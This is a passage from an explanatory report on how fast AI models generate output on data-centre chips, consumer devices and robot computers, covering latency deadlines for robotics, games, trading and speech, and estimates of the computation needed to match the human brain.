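| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard service | Not published | Implied by OpenAI | About 54 | 10 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, B200 | 64 | InferenceX | 40 | 8 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 671B, CoreWeave | 16,384 | MLCommons | 27 | 5 | 3 |

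Even the most crowded service generates text five times as fast as a person reads. At 750 tokens a second, a model generates about 560 words in one second, which a person would need more than two minutes to read.

The lead is smaller when measured by finished work. GPT-5 would have needed between 28 and 280 tokens a second to match people's speed on METR's software tasks. A service running at 27 tokens a second is just below that range, the standard GPT-5.6 service is within it, and Ultrafast runs at 2.7 times the upper end. These comparisons are rough because GPT-5.6 may need more or fewer tokens than GPT-5 for the same work.

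### What the fast chips give up

Groq's and Cerebras' chips rely on SRAM, so they have very little memory. Groq's LP30 chip has about 500 MB of SRAM, and a full rack of 256 has 128 GB, less than half the memory of one Rubin chip. At 8 bits per parameter, Gemma 4 31B's weights alone fill about 62 LP30s. A very large mixture-of-experts model needs more than a thousand LP30s, spread over several racks.

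Cerebras makes each processor from an entire silicon wafer. Its WSE-3 has 44 GB of SRAM, too little to hold GPT-5.6 Sol, so Cerebras (2026) divides the model between wafers by layer. Each token passes through the first group of layers on one wafer, then moves to the next wafer for the next group. Because each layer stays on one wafer, the wafers don't have to combine partial results within every layer, as GPUs that share a layer do. Several wafers can't work on the same token at once to speed up a single stream, but each wafer reads its own weights fast enough that this isn't necessary.

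OpenAI took a different approach with its first chip, Jalapeño, which it developed with Broadcom. The chip has 216 GB of HBM4 with a bandwidth of 15.4 TB/s, according to a second *Hot Chips 2026* report from Tom's Hardware. The table compares these designs with the H100. The last column shows how many chips are needed to hold a trillion parameters at 4 bits each (500 GB), excluding the KV cache.

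| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | Time to read all its memory | Chips for a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groq LP30 | 0.5 GB SRAM | 156 TB/s | 3 microseconds | 1,000 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB SRAM | 21,000 TB/s | 2 microseconds | 12 |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | 216 GB HBM4 | 15.4 TB/s | 14 milliseconds | 3 |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB HBM3 | 3.35 TB/s | 24 milliseconds | 7 |

Together, 128 Jalapeños could in principle read all 500 GB nearly 4,000 times a second, but Tom's Hardware warns that real inference runs far below the bandwidth limit.

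SRAM chips don't come close to their bandwidth limits either. At 3,431 tokens a second, the Groq rack takes 291 microseconds per token. An LP30 can read its entire memory in about 3 microseconds, so reading weights takes only about 1% of that time. Messages between neighbouring chips take 350 nanoseconds each, so about 830 in a row would fill the 291 microseconds. Shortening the chains of messages would speed up this system much more than adding bandwidth.

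Because the Groq rack has little memory, Nvidia sells it for use alongside its GPUs. In the main arrangement that Nvidia (2026) describes, Rubin chips process the prompt and store the KV cache. For each new token, they also compute the attention part of every layer, then pass the result to the Groq chips for the feedforward part. In another arrangement, the Groq chips run the draft model for speculative decoding and send only the drafts to the GPUs. Nvidia reports gains of three to five times over Rubin chips alone for a two-trillion-parameter model with 400,000 tokens of context. The independent test with Gemma is not evidence for or against that claim, because Gemma fits in a single rack.

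OpenAI built one balanced chip instead of pairing specialised ones. It divides inference into prefill, which needs arithmetic, drafting, which needs low latency, and checking, which needs memory bandwidth. The share of each changes with the model and the length of the context, so separate chips for each job would often sit idle. They would also have to send large KV caches to one another.

In OpenAI's own tests, the Jalapeño chip's peak throughput per watt was 1.5 to 1.9 times that of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300. A GB300 draws twice the power, so one Jalapeño has somewhat lower peak throughput than one GB300. OpenAI was running its coding system, Codex, on the chip in May 2026, but the figures it presented compare efficiency and don't show a top speed for one user.

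### The price of a fast tier

The premium for speed has fallen. In February 2026 Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that was 2.5 times as fast and cost six times the normal price, $150 per million output tokens instead of $25, according to Willison's *Claude* (2026). The fast mode of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a newer and more capable model, also offers up to 2.5 times the speed, but costs only twice the normal price, $80 instead of $40. Erdil's α, which measures how much a buyer values speed, had to be at least about 2 for the February offer to be worth taking, but only needs to be 0.8 for the new one.

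Anthropic doesn't say whether better hardware, better software or a smaller profit margin made this possible. It also doesn't give the speed in tokens per second, so customers can't compare it directly with OpenAI's 750. An agent that runs all day at 2.5 times the speed and twice the price per token costs five times as much per hour of writing.

Xiaomi's trial service charged even less relative to its speedup, at three times the price for about ten times the speed. These prices are far below what a single-user cluster would cost in Erdil's model. Extreme speeds remain scarce mainly because companies have few suitable machines. OpenAI says it will widen access to Ultrafast as its capacity grows.

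### Why Epoch AI stopped counting FLOP/s

FLOP/s is the usual unit for comparing AI chips, but it is a poor guide to the performance of machines that spend most of their time moving data. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) proposed an alternative for Epoch AI called the Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many agents' requests a chip can serve at once. In the standard workload, each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the KV cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the index. A chip's score depends on its memory capacity, bandwidth, links to other chips and support for low-precision numbers, as well as its arithmetic speed.

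Nexithon Technologies reports that, by this measure, one GB300 matches about 25 H100s, although its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. One GB300 also matches eight H200s, so an H200 must match about three H100s, even though the two chips do arithmetic at the same speed and differ only in memory.

Memory can have such a large effect because the agents' caches must fit in the space left by the model's weights. Eight H100s have 640 GB between them, so a model with 400 GB of weights leaves 240 GB for caches. With the same model, eight H200s have 728 GB left out of 1,128 GB, enough for about three times as many agents. The links between chips also matter. The GB300 scores about 1.9 times as high as the B300, which uses the same silicon, because fast links join GB300s in groups of 72 and B300s in groups of eight.

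In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), Li applied the index to all the AI chips sold so far. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, their combined capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold. Their 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold, so an estimate based on FLOP/s alone would have understated the growth. Li expects growth to slow because the next generation of chips improves on the GB300 by a factor of about 2.2, compared with a factor of eight from the H200 to the GB300.

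The index is a calculation that doesn't account for software quality. When Epoch AI checked it against real results for Kimi K3, GB300s delivered about half the predicted throughput. In benchmarks with real agents, the GB300's advantage can also be larger than the index predicts. AA-AgentPerf, a test by Artificial Analysis, counts how many coding agents a system can support while keeping each one above a set speed. Nvidia reports that on the test's third speed tier, the GB300 supported up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200. The index implies a factor of about four, after adjusting for the GB300's doubled power draw. One likely reason for the gap is that an H200 can reach a demanding speed only with very small batches. Nvidia also had a strong incentive to choose a tier that favored the GB300.

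The index also measures throughput, so a chip could double its score without writing any faster for a single agent.

### Software and the limits of observed speeds

A published speed is a minimum for what the chips can do under the test conditions, because software changes alone can make the same chips much faster. In February 2026 AMD's MI355X served Qwen3.5 at 192 tokens a second per chip. By May it reached 3,660, after programmers made three changes to an open-source inference engine. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) gives this example and another in which the wiring made the difference. B200s serving DeepSeek-R1 produced 941 tokens a second each in an eight-chip server and 4,130 each in a rack of 72.

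Those figures measure throughput, and the gains for a single user may have been smaller. Still, the figures make it risky to treat any measurement from early 2026 as an upper limit.

Storage can also limit a service's speed. The storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius replayed real coding sessions on eight B300s for eight hours, with 512 sessions active at a time. The chips didn't have enough memory to keep every agent's KV cache, so 60% of their prefill work went to recalculating context they had already processed. Saving the caches to solid-state drives raised output 3.7-fold and increased the share of successful requests that began within five seconds from 44% to 97%. Nexithon Technologies presents this as a model of good benchmarking because the companies described the workload, stated how heavy the load was, and ran the test for hours, though WEKA was testing the kind of product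 it sells.

Published speeds also cover only what companies choose to sell. A company that offers 50 tokens per second may have hardware that could deliver 500 to a single customer, but at a price nobody would pay. Companies can run their unreleased models however they like.

### Phones, laptops and gaming PCs

Consumer devices normally serve one person, so memory bandwidth sets their top speed. An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up 4 GB, and dividing typical bandwidths by that gives these upper limits:

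| Device | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Maximum tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| High-end phone | 77 | 19 |
| Thin laptop | 136 | 34 |
| MacBook Pro with M4 Max | 546 | 137 |
| Gaming PC with RTX 5090 | 1,792 | 448 |

At 19 tokens a second, a phone would generate text 3.6 times as fast as a person reads, but real speeds are lower than these limits. Chen's L4, whose 300 GB/s bandwidth is between those of the two laptops, reached 57 tokens a second, about three quarters of its limit, with a slightly smaller model at 4.25 bits. Fast graphics cards probably fall further short of their limits, as Chen's H100 did.

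These devices slow down as the context grows. Patel and Singh (2026) calculate in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that Llama 3 8B needs 537 MB of KV cache for about 4,000 tokens and 17.2 GB for 128,000. The phone's limit drops to 17 tokens a second with 4,000 tokens of context and to 9 with 32,000. The cache for 128,000 tokens would not fit in the phone's memory.

Mixture-of-experts models suit home computers with a lot of fairly slow memory. GPT-OSS-120B has about 5 billion active parameters, so at 4 bits it reads only about 2.5 GB per token, but its weights take up about 60 GB. That is too much for an RTX 5090, which has 32 GB, but it fits on a desktop machine with 128 GB of memory. With a bandwidth of 256 GB/s, such a machine could generate at most about 100 tokens a second. That is faster per user than the crowded data-centre services above, although their models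 are several times larger.

Independent measurements are harder to find for such machines than for data-centre chips. In *Testing inference at all system scales*, Artificial Analysis announced tests of portable devices for August 2026 and of workstations for late 2026. The limits in the table are calculated and do not account for phones slowing down when they get hot.

### Faster tokens and finished tasks

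To simulate the time agents spend waiting for other software, AA-AgentPerf adds a typical delay of one second each time an agent uses a tool, such as running a test or searching a file. For example, an agent might need 20 steps to fix a bug, writing 500 tokens and then waiting one second for a tool at each step.

At 54 tokens a second, the standard speed of GPT-5.6 Sol, each step takes 9.3 seconds of writing and one second of waiting, and the job takes 3 minutes and 25 seconds. At 750 tokens a second, the writing takes 0.67 seconds per step and the job takes 33 seconds. The job finishes only 6.2 times as fast, even though the model writes 14 times as fast, because the waiting time stays the same. If a ten-second test replaced the one-second wait, the job would finish only 1.8 times as fast.

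Cerebras measured similar gains on real tasks. With Ultrafast, GPT-5.6 Sol completed a sample of legal, financial and engineering work 5.6 times as fast as on the standard service. It was 6.9 times as fast on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic problems where the model spends most of its time writing. By Amdahl's law, if writing did speed up 14-fold, it had taken up 88% of the original time on the work sample and 92% on the exam questions. If writing then took no time at all, the model would complete the work sample at most 8.7 times as fast as on the standard service.

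Longer reasoning can cancel much of the remaining gain in speed. According to Firecrawl, a company that sells web-search tools for AI agents, Claude Fable 5.1 generated 140 million tokens to complete Artificial Analysis' main set of tests, compared with 83 million for its predecessor, Fable 5. With 69% more tokens to generate, and assuming both models have the same normal speed, the newer model running 2.5 times as fast would finish the tests only about 1.5 times as fast as Fable 5.

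## Robots, vehicles and speech: deadlines set by the physical world

A slow coding agent finishes late, but its files stay as they were while the model computes. A robot's surroundings keep changing.

Many robot arms take a new command 50 times a second, or every 20 milliseconds, and the loops that control force run several hundred times a second. An ordinary video camera delivers a picture every 33 milliseconds. A car at 108 km/h covers 3 metres in 100 milliseconds. American highway engineers allow a driver 2.5 seconds to notice a hazard and start braking, so a computer that needs half a second would start braking 60 metres sooner at that speed. Tanya Stivers and colleagues compared conversations in ten languages in 2009 and found an average gap between speakers of about 200 milliseconds.

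### A budget of 20 milliseconds

Many recent robots run vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. A model of this kind with 7 billion 16-bit parameters has 14 GB of weights. *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025) lists a memory bandwidth of 273 GB/s and a maximum power draw of 130 watts for Jetson Thor, Nvidia's computer for humanoid robots. Each pass through the model requires reading all the weights from memory, so on Thor it would take at least 14/273 seconds, or 51 milliseconds, while a 50 Hz control loop allows only 20 milliseconds.

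Writing out an action takes longer still. Early models of this kind, such as RT-2 and OpenVLA, write each action as a series of tokens, and *ActionFlow* (2025) points out that the delay grows in proportion to their number. OpenVLA uses seven tokens: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. These are the minimum times on Thor:

| Weights | Size (GB) | One pass (ms) | Seven tokens (ms) |
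|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 14 | 51 | 359 |
| 8-bit | 7 | 26 | 179 |
| 4-bit | 3.5 | 13 | 90 |

With 4-bit weights, one pass fits into 20 milliseconds, but seven do not. Seven passes at 16 bits would need 4.9 TB/s of memory bandwidth, more than an H100 has. Real delays are also longer than these minimums, as Chen found in single-stream measurements.

Faster arithmetic alone would not help much. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) compares Thor with the RTX 5090, a gaming card. Thor can do slightly more 16-bit arithmetic per second but has less than a sixth of the card's memory bandwidth. The docking model's theoretical minimum time is 108 milliseconds on the card and 340 milliseconds on Thor. The card took 225 milliseconds, and if Thor exceeded its minimum by the same factor, it would take about 700 milliseconds.

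Nvidia's next robot module, the T3000, is due in early 2027. It has less than half the arithmetic speed of the current T5000 but the same bandwidth, and Nvidia says it runs models about equally fast. *VLA-HWBench* (2026) concludes that robots need bandwidth more than peak arithmetic speed, and that they also need a fast main processor to prepare the camera images.

### Planning a second of movement at once

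The usual way around the limit is to predict many actions at once. Physical Intelligence's π0 model outputs a chunk of 50 actions, or one second of movement at 50 Hz. Like a text diffusion model, it starts from random numbers and refines the whole chunk over several passes.

Only a small part of π0's network has to run repeatedly. *Running VLAs at Real-time Speed* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes about 3 billion parameters that process the images and instruction once, and another 300 million that refine the actions in ten passes. At 16 bits, the first part reads about 6 GB of weights, and the ten passes together read another 6 GB. The minimum time on Thor is therefore 44 milliseconds per chunk, or less than a millisecond per action.

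*How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) estimates that π0 can generate 19 chunks a second on Thor, or one every 53 milliseconds. *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026) measures 127 milliseconds per chunk for π0's successor, π0.5, on Thor and 310 milliseconds on Orin, the previous generation. All three times are far shorter than the one second of movement that a chunk contains.

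But chunks make the robot slower to react. In the standard arrangement, π0.5 carries out 25 of its 50 actions, then stops while it computes the next chunk from a new picture. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) ran it on a computer across a local network in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*. The model took 76 milliseconds, and the network added 10 to 20 milliseconds. With those delays, the robot stands still about 15% of the time. If an object moves just after the camera takes a picture, the robot may not respond for almost 0.7 seconds.

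The robot would not have to stop if the model finished within one 20-millisecond step, but *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) describes this as practically unattainable. The model can instead compute the next chunk of actions while the robot carries out the current one, but the two chunks may not fit together. If the old plan takes the arm over an obstacle and the new one takes it underneath, switching halfway causes a violent jerk, and averaging the two could steer the arm into the obstacle.

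Black and colleagues' solution, real-time chunking, works as follows:

1. The program uses recent delays to estimate how many actions the robot will carry out before the new chunk is ready. With a delay of about 115 milliseconds, that is around six.
2. It fixes those actions at the start of the new chunk, since they will happen anyway.
3. The model fills in the rest using the latest picture. The program pulls these actions towards the old plan, strongly at first and more weakly further ahead.
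4. The robot switches to the new chunk as soon as it is ready.

The researchers tested real-time chunking on a two-armed robot with six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, folding shirts and plugging in a network cable. They ran 480 attempts over 28 hours of robot time, adding 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay to some. Real-time chunking completed the most work per unit of time at every delay, and its rate did not fall as the delay grew. The version that stopped to compute slowed down steadily. Two versions that averaged overlapping chunks made the robot shake so much under the added delays that they triggered its protective stop.

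These results show that a robot can move smoothly with a slow model, but most of the tasks allow plenty of time because the objects, such as a shirt on a table, stay still. The fixed actions can't respond to anything new, so a robot with a 300-millisecond delay takes at least 300 milliseconds to react. *Reactive Real-Time Flow Policies via Asynchronous Distribution Alignment* (2026) found that if the human demonstrators' movements depended on what they had done earlier, real-time chunking can also make the robot use a narrower range of movements than the original model would.

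*Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) describes a similar design, in which the model's input includes the actions the robot has yet to carry out. The model takes 80 milliseconds per chunk on an RTX 4090 gaming card, so the robot does not run out of commands as long as the remaining actions last at least that long.

### Catching a falling pen

Faster reactions require a faster model. Ma and colleagues started with a plain version of π0 that took 106.5 milliseconds on an RTX 4090 with two camera views. Recording the kernel launches in a CUDA graph roughly halved the time. Rewriting some calculations in shorter, equivalent forms saved another 7 to 8 milliseconds, and tuning and merging kernels brought the total down to 27.3 milliseconds. They estimate that no program could run this model on that card in less than 20.6 milliseconds.

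The model takes 27.3 milliseconds per frame, which is fast enough to process every frame from a 30-frame-per-second camera. If it took 34 milliseconds, it would have to skip some frames, and it would not detect an event in a skipped frame until it processed the next one.

In the test, one gripper dropped a marker pen and a second gripper below had to catch it by closing at the right moment. After training on several hundred automatically collected examples, the model caught the pen every time. The whole system reacted in under 200 milliseconds, about as fast as an average person. A falling object drops about 20 centimetres in that time. The skill is narrow, since the gripper only has to choose when to close, but the test shows that a model with 3 billion parameters can meet a deadline this short.

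Smaller models make these deadlines easier to meet. *TurboVLA* (2026) describes one that runs 32 times a second on the same card and uses less than 1 GB of memory. Thor could read 1 GB in under 4 milliseconds.

### Slow planners and fast controllers

Some robots use a large network to plan a few times a second and a small, fast one to turn the plan into movements. Black and colleagues note that this design limits the size of the fast network and requires its own training method.

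*LiteVLA-H* (2026) applies the idea to drones with a single model that works at two rates. On a Jetson AGX Orin, it produces a one-token steering command in 51 milliseconds and a two- or three-sentence description of the scene in 154 to 165 milliseconds. If it produced a description with every command, the drone could steer only about six times a second, so the model describes the scene less often, in the background. Processing the image and instruction takes 48 of the 51 milliseconds, so shortening the command would save almost no time.

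### When a wrong answer beats a late one

Language models that make decisions have a similar choice between speed and quality. Lin and Wang (2026), in *StreamDecisionBench*, simulated applications that keep using a model's latest answer until a newer one arrives. One, for instance, decides whether to pause a call recorder while a customer reads out card details. If a model is right with probability U, takes L seconds to answer, and the correct answer changes every D seconds on average, then

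share of time with the right answer ≈ U × (1 − L/D)

provided the correct answer never changes again within L seconds. GPT-6 Astra, at its lowest reasoning effort, was right 99.9% of the time but took 2.35 seconds. Jev, a commercial model built for quick decisions, was right only 62.4% of the time but took 0.23. By the formula, Jev is the better choice if the correct answer changes more often than about every six seconds. When it changed about every 21 seconds, the formula gives Astra 89%, close to the measured 87.5%.

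Over a range of update speeds, Jev scored 58.5% and Astra 49.5%. The best result, 69.5%, came from another fast model whose answers Astra corrected when there was time. Lin and Wang calculated that score from separate recordings, so it excludes any delay from running both models at once.

In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models from one family in the fighting game *Street Fighter* and in simulated share trading. The mixed-precision versions of these models store some layers in 4 bits and the rest in 8.

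| Task | Model | Time per decision (ms) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Street Fighter* | 1.5 billion, 8-bit | 142 | −1.25 rating |
| *Street Fighter* | 3 billion, mixed | 195 | 5.99 rating |
| *Street Fighter* | 3 billion, 8-bit | 222 | 2.19 rating |
| *Street Fighter* | 7 billion, 8-bit | 394 | −0.44 rating |
| Trading | 7 billion, 8-bit | 394 | −12.9% a day |
| Trading | 14 billion, mixed | 713 | +26.5% a day |
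| Trading | 14 billion, 8-bit | 801 | +23.1% a day |
| Trading | 14 billion, 16-bit | 1,302 | +17.2% a day |

In the game, the 3-billion-parameter model beat the stronger but slower 7-billion one. The smallest model was even faster but played badly, and its extra speed was useless because the game accepts only about five actions a second. In trading, the 7-billion model answered twice as fast as the 14-billion one but lost money. The trading simulation covers two shares on a single day and assumes that prices worsen steadily with delay, so its 26% daily return is not a realistic expectation. The ranking of the models still supports the idea that speed helps only when a model's decisions are good enough.

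### Reasoning while the game moves on

In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested models on three simple games that advance after a set number of generated tokens, whether or not the model has chosen a move. A model that planned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 when each step lasted 32,000 tokens and 0.05 when it lasted 4,000. They also ran two models in parallel, where a fast model chose each move after reading the slow model's unfinished reasoning. For the same reduction in step length, the pair's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58.

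Even the hardest setting was slow by human standards. Generating 4,000 tokens takes 74 seconds at GPT-5.6 Sol's standard speed of about 54 tokens a second, and more than five seconds at Ultrafast's 750 tokens a second.

Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, shortened the steps to between 50 and 400 tokens and trained a 4-billion-parameter model for them. At 50 tokens per step, a model trained on games that paused while it reasoned scored 0.02 in *Snake*. Training on a game that kept running raised the score to 0.55. Showing the model new positions while it reasoned raised it to 0.60, and gradually speeding up the games during training raised it to 0.85. On a version of *Snake* not used in training, the full method reached only 0.60. Much of the failure under time pressure therefore comes from how developers train models, and faster hardware isn't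 the only remedy.

Larger models fail too when the task is unfamiliar. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything-RT*, built 100 small visual games, such as typing a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. The model sees screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard. The same game can run at normal speed, run slowly, or pause until the model acts. GPT-6 Astra solved these percentages of the hardest versions:

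| Game speed | Low reasoning effort | Very high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8% | 9% |
| 4 times slower | – | 17% |
| 16 times slower | – | 48% |
| 64 times slower | 42% | 57% |
| Paused | 58% | 75% |

More reasoning adds 17 points when the game pauses for the model to respond, but only one point when the game keeps running. One of the researchers, who had not seen the games before, solved 9 of 20 (45%) at normal speed. By this rough comparison, Astra would need to run about 16 times as fast to match a person. OpenAI's Ultrafast mode speeds up another model's writing by nearly that much, but it may not speed up screenshot processing as much.

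Astra did better when it could write programs. For the moving keyboard, it wrote a script that found each key in the image and clicked it within 200 milliseconds, which raised its score at normal speed from 9% to 31%. The model had in effect built its own fast controller, but such scripts work only if simple code can recognise the relevant objects in the image.

Adding a planner doesn't always help. *System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) tested a small, fast model that played *Doom* and called a larger model, the planner, whenever it seemed stuck. The game kept running while the planner reasoned, even if that took 12 seconds. None of the combinations of player and planner reached the exit in 33 games. The planner's advice led the player to explore more of the map, but the planner often mistook ordinary doors for locked ones. The game's text description didn't distinguish between them, so a faster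 planner would have made the same mistake.

### Conversation

Preparing even a single word takes about 600 milliseconds, so people keep the gaps between turns to a fifth of a second by preparing their reply while the other person is still talking. Early voice assistants waited until the user had finished, then used three models in turn to transcribe the speech, write a reply and read it aloud. OpenAI reported that its own system had an average delay of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. In May 2024 it introduced GPT-4o, which processes and produces sound directly, and reported an average delay of 0.32 seconds.

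Later that year the French laboratory Kyutai reported a latency of about 0.2 seconds for its speech model Moshi on a single L4, the small Nvidia chip in Chen's tests. Moshi has about 7 billion parameters and produces sound in steps of 80 milliseconds. A pass through 7 billion parameters takes at least 51 milliseconds on Thor, so a robot could run a model like this on board, with up to 29 milliseconds left in each step for the smaller network that generates the sound.

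Reasoning makes conversation harder because the user has to wait while the model reasons. Writing 500 tokens of reasoning before speaking takes nine seconds at GPT-5.6 Sol's standard speed and 0.7 seconds at Ultrafast speed. In *Never Stop Thinking*, Li and Shi (2026) let models keep reasoning during the conversation. All seven models scored higher across 120 scenarios, and the gain was statistically significant for five, though another language model did the grading.

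Spoken instructions have a looser deadline. Lin and Wang cite an experiment in which people following step-by-step guidance worked 12% slower when the instructions lagged by 1.65 seconds and 26% slower at 3 seconds.

### On board or in a data centre

A robot can also send its pictures to a larger computer elsewhere. *SmolVLA* (2025) describes software that sends each of the robot's observations to a server and returns a chunk of actions. Black and colleagues cite a network delay of 13 milliseconds for π0 over a wired connection in perfect conditions and warn that ordinary connections can easily exceed 20.

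With 20 milliseconds of network delay, Ma and colleagues' RTX 4090 could return a chunk in about 47 milliseconds. Thor, running a similar model on board, took 127 milliseconds. Better software would narrow the gap, but Thor's bandwidth prevents it from going below about 44 milliseconds. A nearby server is therefore often faster for a large model, as long as the connection holds.

A remote computer is unsuitable if the robot needs a fresh decision every 20 milliseconds, since network delay could take up all of that time. Light in fibre takes at least 20 milliseconds to travel to a data centre 2,000 kilometres away and back. A signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel from the Moon to Earth and back, which rules out remote control of any quick manoeuvre by a lunar rover.

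Reliability is often a stronger reason to compute on board. A car has to meet its hard deadline for braking even in a tunnel with no signal, so driverless taxis steer and brake with computers inside the car. On-board computers can have delays too, and Maheshwari describes a feature of Thor that reserves part of the chip for urgent work so that long reasoning can't hold up the controls.

On-board hardware can already handle driving, drone guidance and simple spoken conversation in real time. Household handling tasks are also feasible. Black and colleagues ran these tasks over a network, but real-time chunking tolerated delays of about 300 milliseconds, more than twice the time Thor takes to run π0.5.

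Advanced reasoning is much harder to fit on board. Thor's 128 GB of memory can't hold a trillion-parameter model, even at 4 bits per parameter. A dense 70-billion-parameter model fits at 4 bits, but Thor could generate at most about 8 tokens a second with it, roughly Epoch AI's figure for the speed of human thought. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 tokens or more on software work that takes a human an hour. Generating that many tokens on Thor would take at least about three and a half hours.

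## Estimates of the computation needed to match the brain

A programmer's brain uses about 20 watts, less than a sixth of Thor's maximum power, and does in one hour software work that would take Thor hours. Thor would need that long because of how current language models work, and a better program might need much less computation. The brain is a natural basis for estimating how much computation is enough, because it is the only known system that can do everything people do, and it works at human speed. If a computer could match the brain's performance with a certain number of FLOP/s, that number would be enough for human-level AI in real time.

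*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is a long and widely used attempt at an estimate. Carlsmith wrote it for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, after consulting more than 30 experts.

Carlsmith compares estimating the computation needed to match the brain to estimating how many bricks it takes to build a bridge. If an existing bridge over the river contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough. A cleverer design might need far fewer, but you can't find out how many by counting the bricks in the existing bridge. If that bridge is made of steel, you first have to work out how many bricks could do the job of a given amount of steel.

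Neurons don't perform FLOP, but researchers can estimate how many FLOP/s would be sufficient to replace them. Even if the estimate is good, the minimum could be much lower. Carlsmith looked for a sufficient amount in four ways.

### Counting spikes

The first, which he calls the mechanistic method, adds up the computation needed to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. Neurons communicate mainly through brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along a neuron to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons, and raises or lowers the voltage of each receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. If a neuron's voltage rises far enough, it fires a spike.

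The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith assumes that each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. Multiplying these gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second. Several older estimates assumed about 100 spikes per second, which looks far too high because Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

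In the simplest model, a spike adds the strength of the synapse to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. Carlsmith's high figure of 100 FLOP allows for details such as how a spike's effect builds up and fades over several milliseconds, for which one earlier researcher had allotted 40 FLOP. The total for synapses is therefore 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Deciding when each neuron fires costs extra. There are only about 10^11 neurons, at least a thousand times fewer than synapses, but a simulation may have to update every neuron many times a second even if no spike arrives. The cost depends on the model of the neuron:

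| Model of a neuron | FLOP per update | Time between updates | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 | 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model, which imitates many firing patterns | 13 | 1 ms | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which calculates the flow of ions | 120 | 0.1 ms | 10^17 |
| Deep neural network trained to imitate one neuron | 2 × 10^7 | 1 ms | 2 × 10^21 |

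Carlsmith considers the Hodgkin–Huxley model more detailed than necessary and uses it as his high estimate.

The brain also learns, mostly by changing the strengths of its synapses. Nobody knows what rule these changes follow, but many candidates require little computation. Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run them. Some changes are also rare. In adult mice, only 3 to 5% of the tiny outgrowths that carry synapses appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike for learning.

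Other kinds of signalling add little computation in his estimate. Many chemical signals spread slowly and act on whole groups of cells. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate each uses only about 3% as much energy.

The overall range is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The ranges for synapses, firing and learning are similar, but they were not calculated independently. Carlsmith explains that he started from one FLOP per spike and found that allowing up to 100 times more would also cover the other computational requirements.

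### Scaling up from the eye

The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, then scales up the computer's cost to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec applied it in 1988 to the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, which took his robot vision programs about 100 calculations each time. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. At ten detections a second for each fibre, the retina needs

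10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 calculations per second

Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 calculations per second. Carlsmith scales up by several other measures. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses, so estimates range from 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second depending on the measure.

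The retina does more than Moravec assumed. It also anticipates the path of moving objects and adapts to changes in brightness, among other things. Newer neural-network models, built to predict the spikes that the retina sends to the brain, need much more computation than he estimated. One uses about 22 billion FLOP/s to predict the output of 2,500 cells from an image of 50 by 50 pixels, or roughly 10^7 FLOP/s per cell. Another uses about 10^8 per cell. At these rates, a retina of a million cells would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling up to the whole brain gives between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s.

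This is weak evidence that the brain needs so much computation. The researchers chose large networks to predict spikes accurately and hadn't shown that smaller ones would fail. Reproducing every spike may also be unnecessary for seeing. EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, takes 10^9 FLOP per image. At ten images a second, about as many as a person can recognise, it needs 10^10 FLOP/s. That is half as much as the first retina model needs, although EfficientNet-B2's images have about 20 times as many pixels.

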